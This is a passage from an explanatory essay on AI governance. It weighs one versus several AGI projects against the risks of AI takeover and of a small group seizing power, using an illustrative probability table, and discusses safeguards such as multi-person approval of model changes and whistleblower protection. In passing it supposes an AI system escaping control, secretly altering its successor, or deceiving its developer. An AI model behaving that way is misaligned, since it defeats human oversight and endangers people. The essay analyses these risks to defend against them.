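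In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that merging the leading projects into one would remove the checks and balances that competing companies provide, making it easier for a few people to seize power. They were unsure whether a merger would reduce or increase dangerous racing. The Harvard Salient's objection to Ball's restrictions is similar.

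Drago and Laine favour spreading AI widely. They want tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, so that ordinary people keep their economic importance. They accept that wide access to AI requires protection against catastrophes, and propose strengthening defences, for example against pandemics and cyberattacks, without central control of AI.

Some dangerous abilities may be much easier to spread than to defend against. Anthropic's policy calls for strong protection against the theft of models that could help people make biological weapons. If a developer published such a model for anyone to download, protection against theft would no longer help, and other people could remove the model's safeguards. Wide distribution also gives more groups the chance to build a system that escapes control, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one such system would be enough to kill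 everyone.

#### Example: one project or five

Suppose that each project that builds a superintelligence has a 4% chance of losing control of it, independently of the others. With one project, the chance of a takeover is 4%. With five, the chance that at least one loses control is

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Suppose also that a small group would have a 10% chance of using a single project to seize power, but only a 2% chance if there were five, because the others could resist. The last column adds the two chances, ignoring the small overlap between them.

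| | Takeover by AI | Seizure of power by a small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project, 4% chance of losing control | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Five projects, 4% chance each | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| One project, 1% chance of losing control | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Five projects, 1% chance each | 5% | 2% | 7% |

A single project is safer than five if AI is hard to control, but less safe if control is easier. People who disagree about central control may therefore agree that both dangers are serious and disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. The numbers are invented and leave out two important effects. Racing might make each of the five projects more careless, but the projects might also all fail or all succeed together, which would bring the chance of a takeover below 18%.

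The total also treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Someone who expects a takeover to kill everyone but a human regime to fall eventually would give the first column more weight and might prefer one project in both cases.

### Measures that reduce both risks

Some safeguards protect against both rogue AI and power-hungry people. Requiring several people to approve any change to a powerful model makes it harder for an AI system to secretly alter its successor, or for an executive to make the model loyal to himself. Anthropic recommends controls on insiders for both purposes.

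Protection for whistleblowers is another example. If legal protection raised each person's chance of exposing the 20-person plot in the earlier illustration from 1% to 5%, the chance that it stayed secret would fall from 82% to 36%:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The same employees could report a model that was deceiving its developer. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but lawmakers wrote those protections with catastrophic risk in mind, so an employee who reported a political plot might not qualify. According to MultiState, the final RAISE Act omits whistleblower protections, as well as the third-party audits that would have let outsiders check developers' claims about their models.
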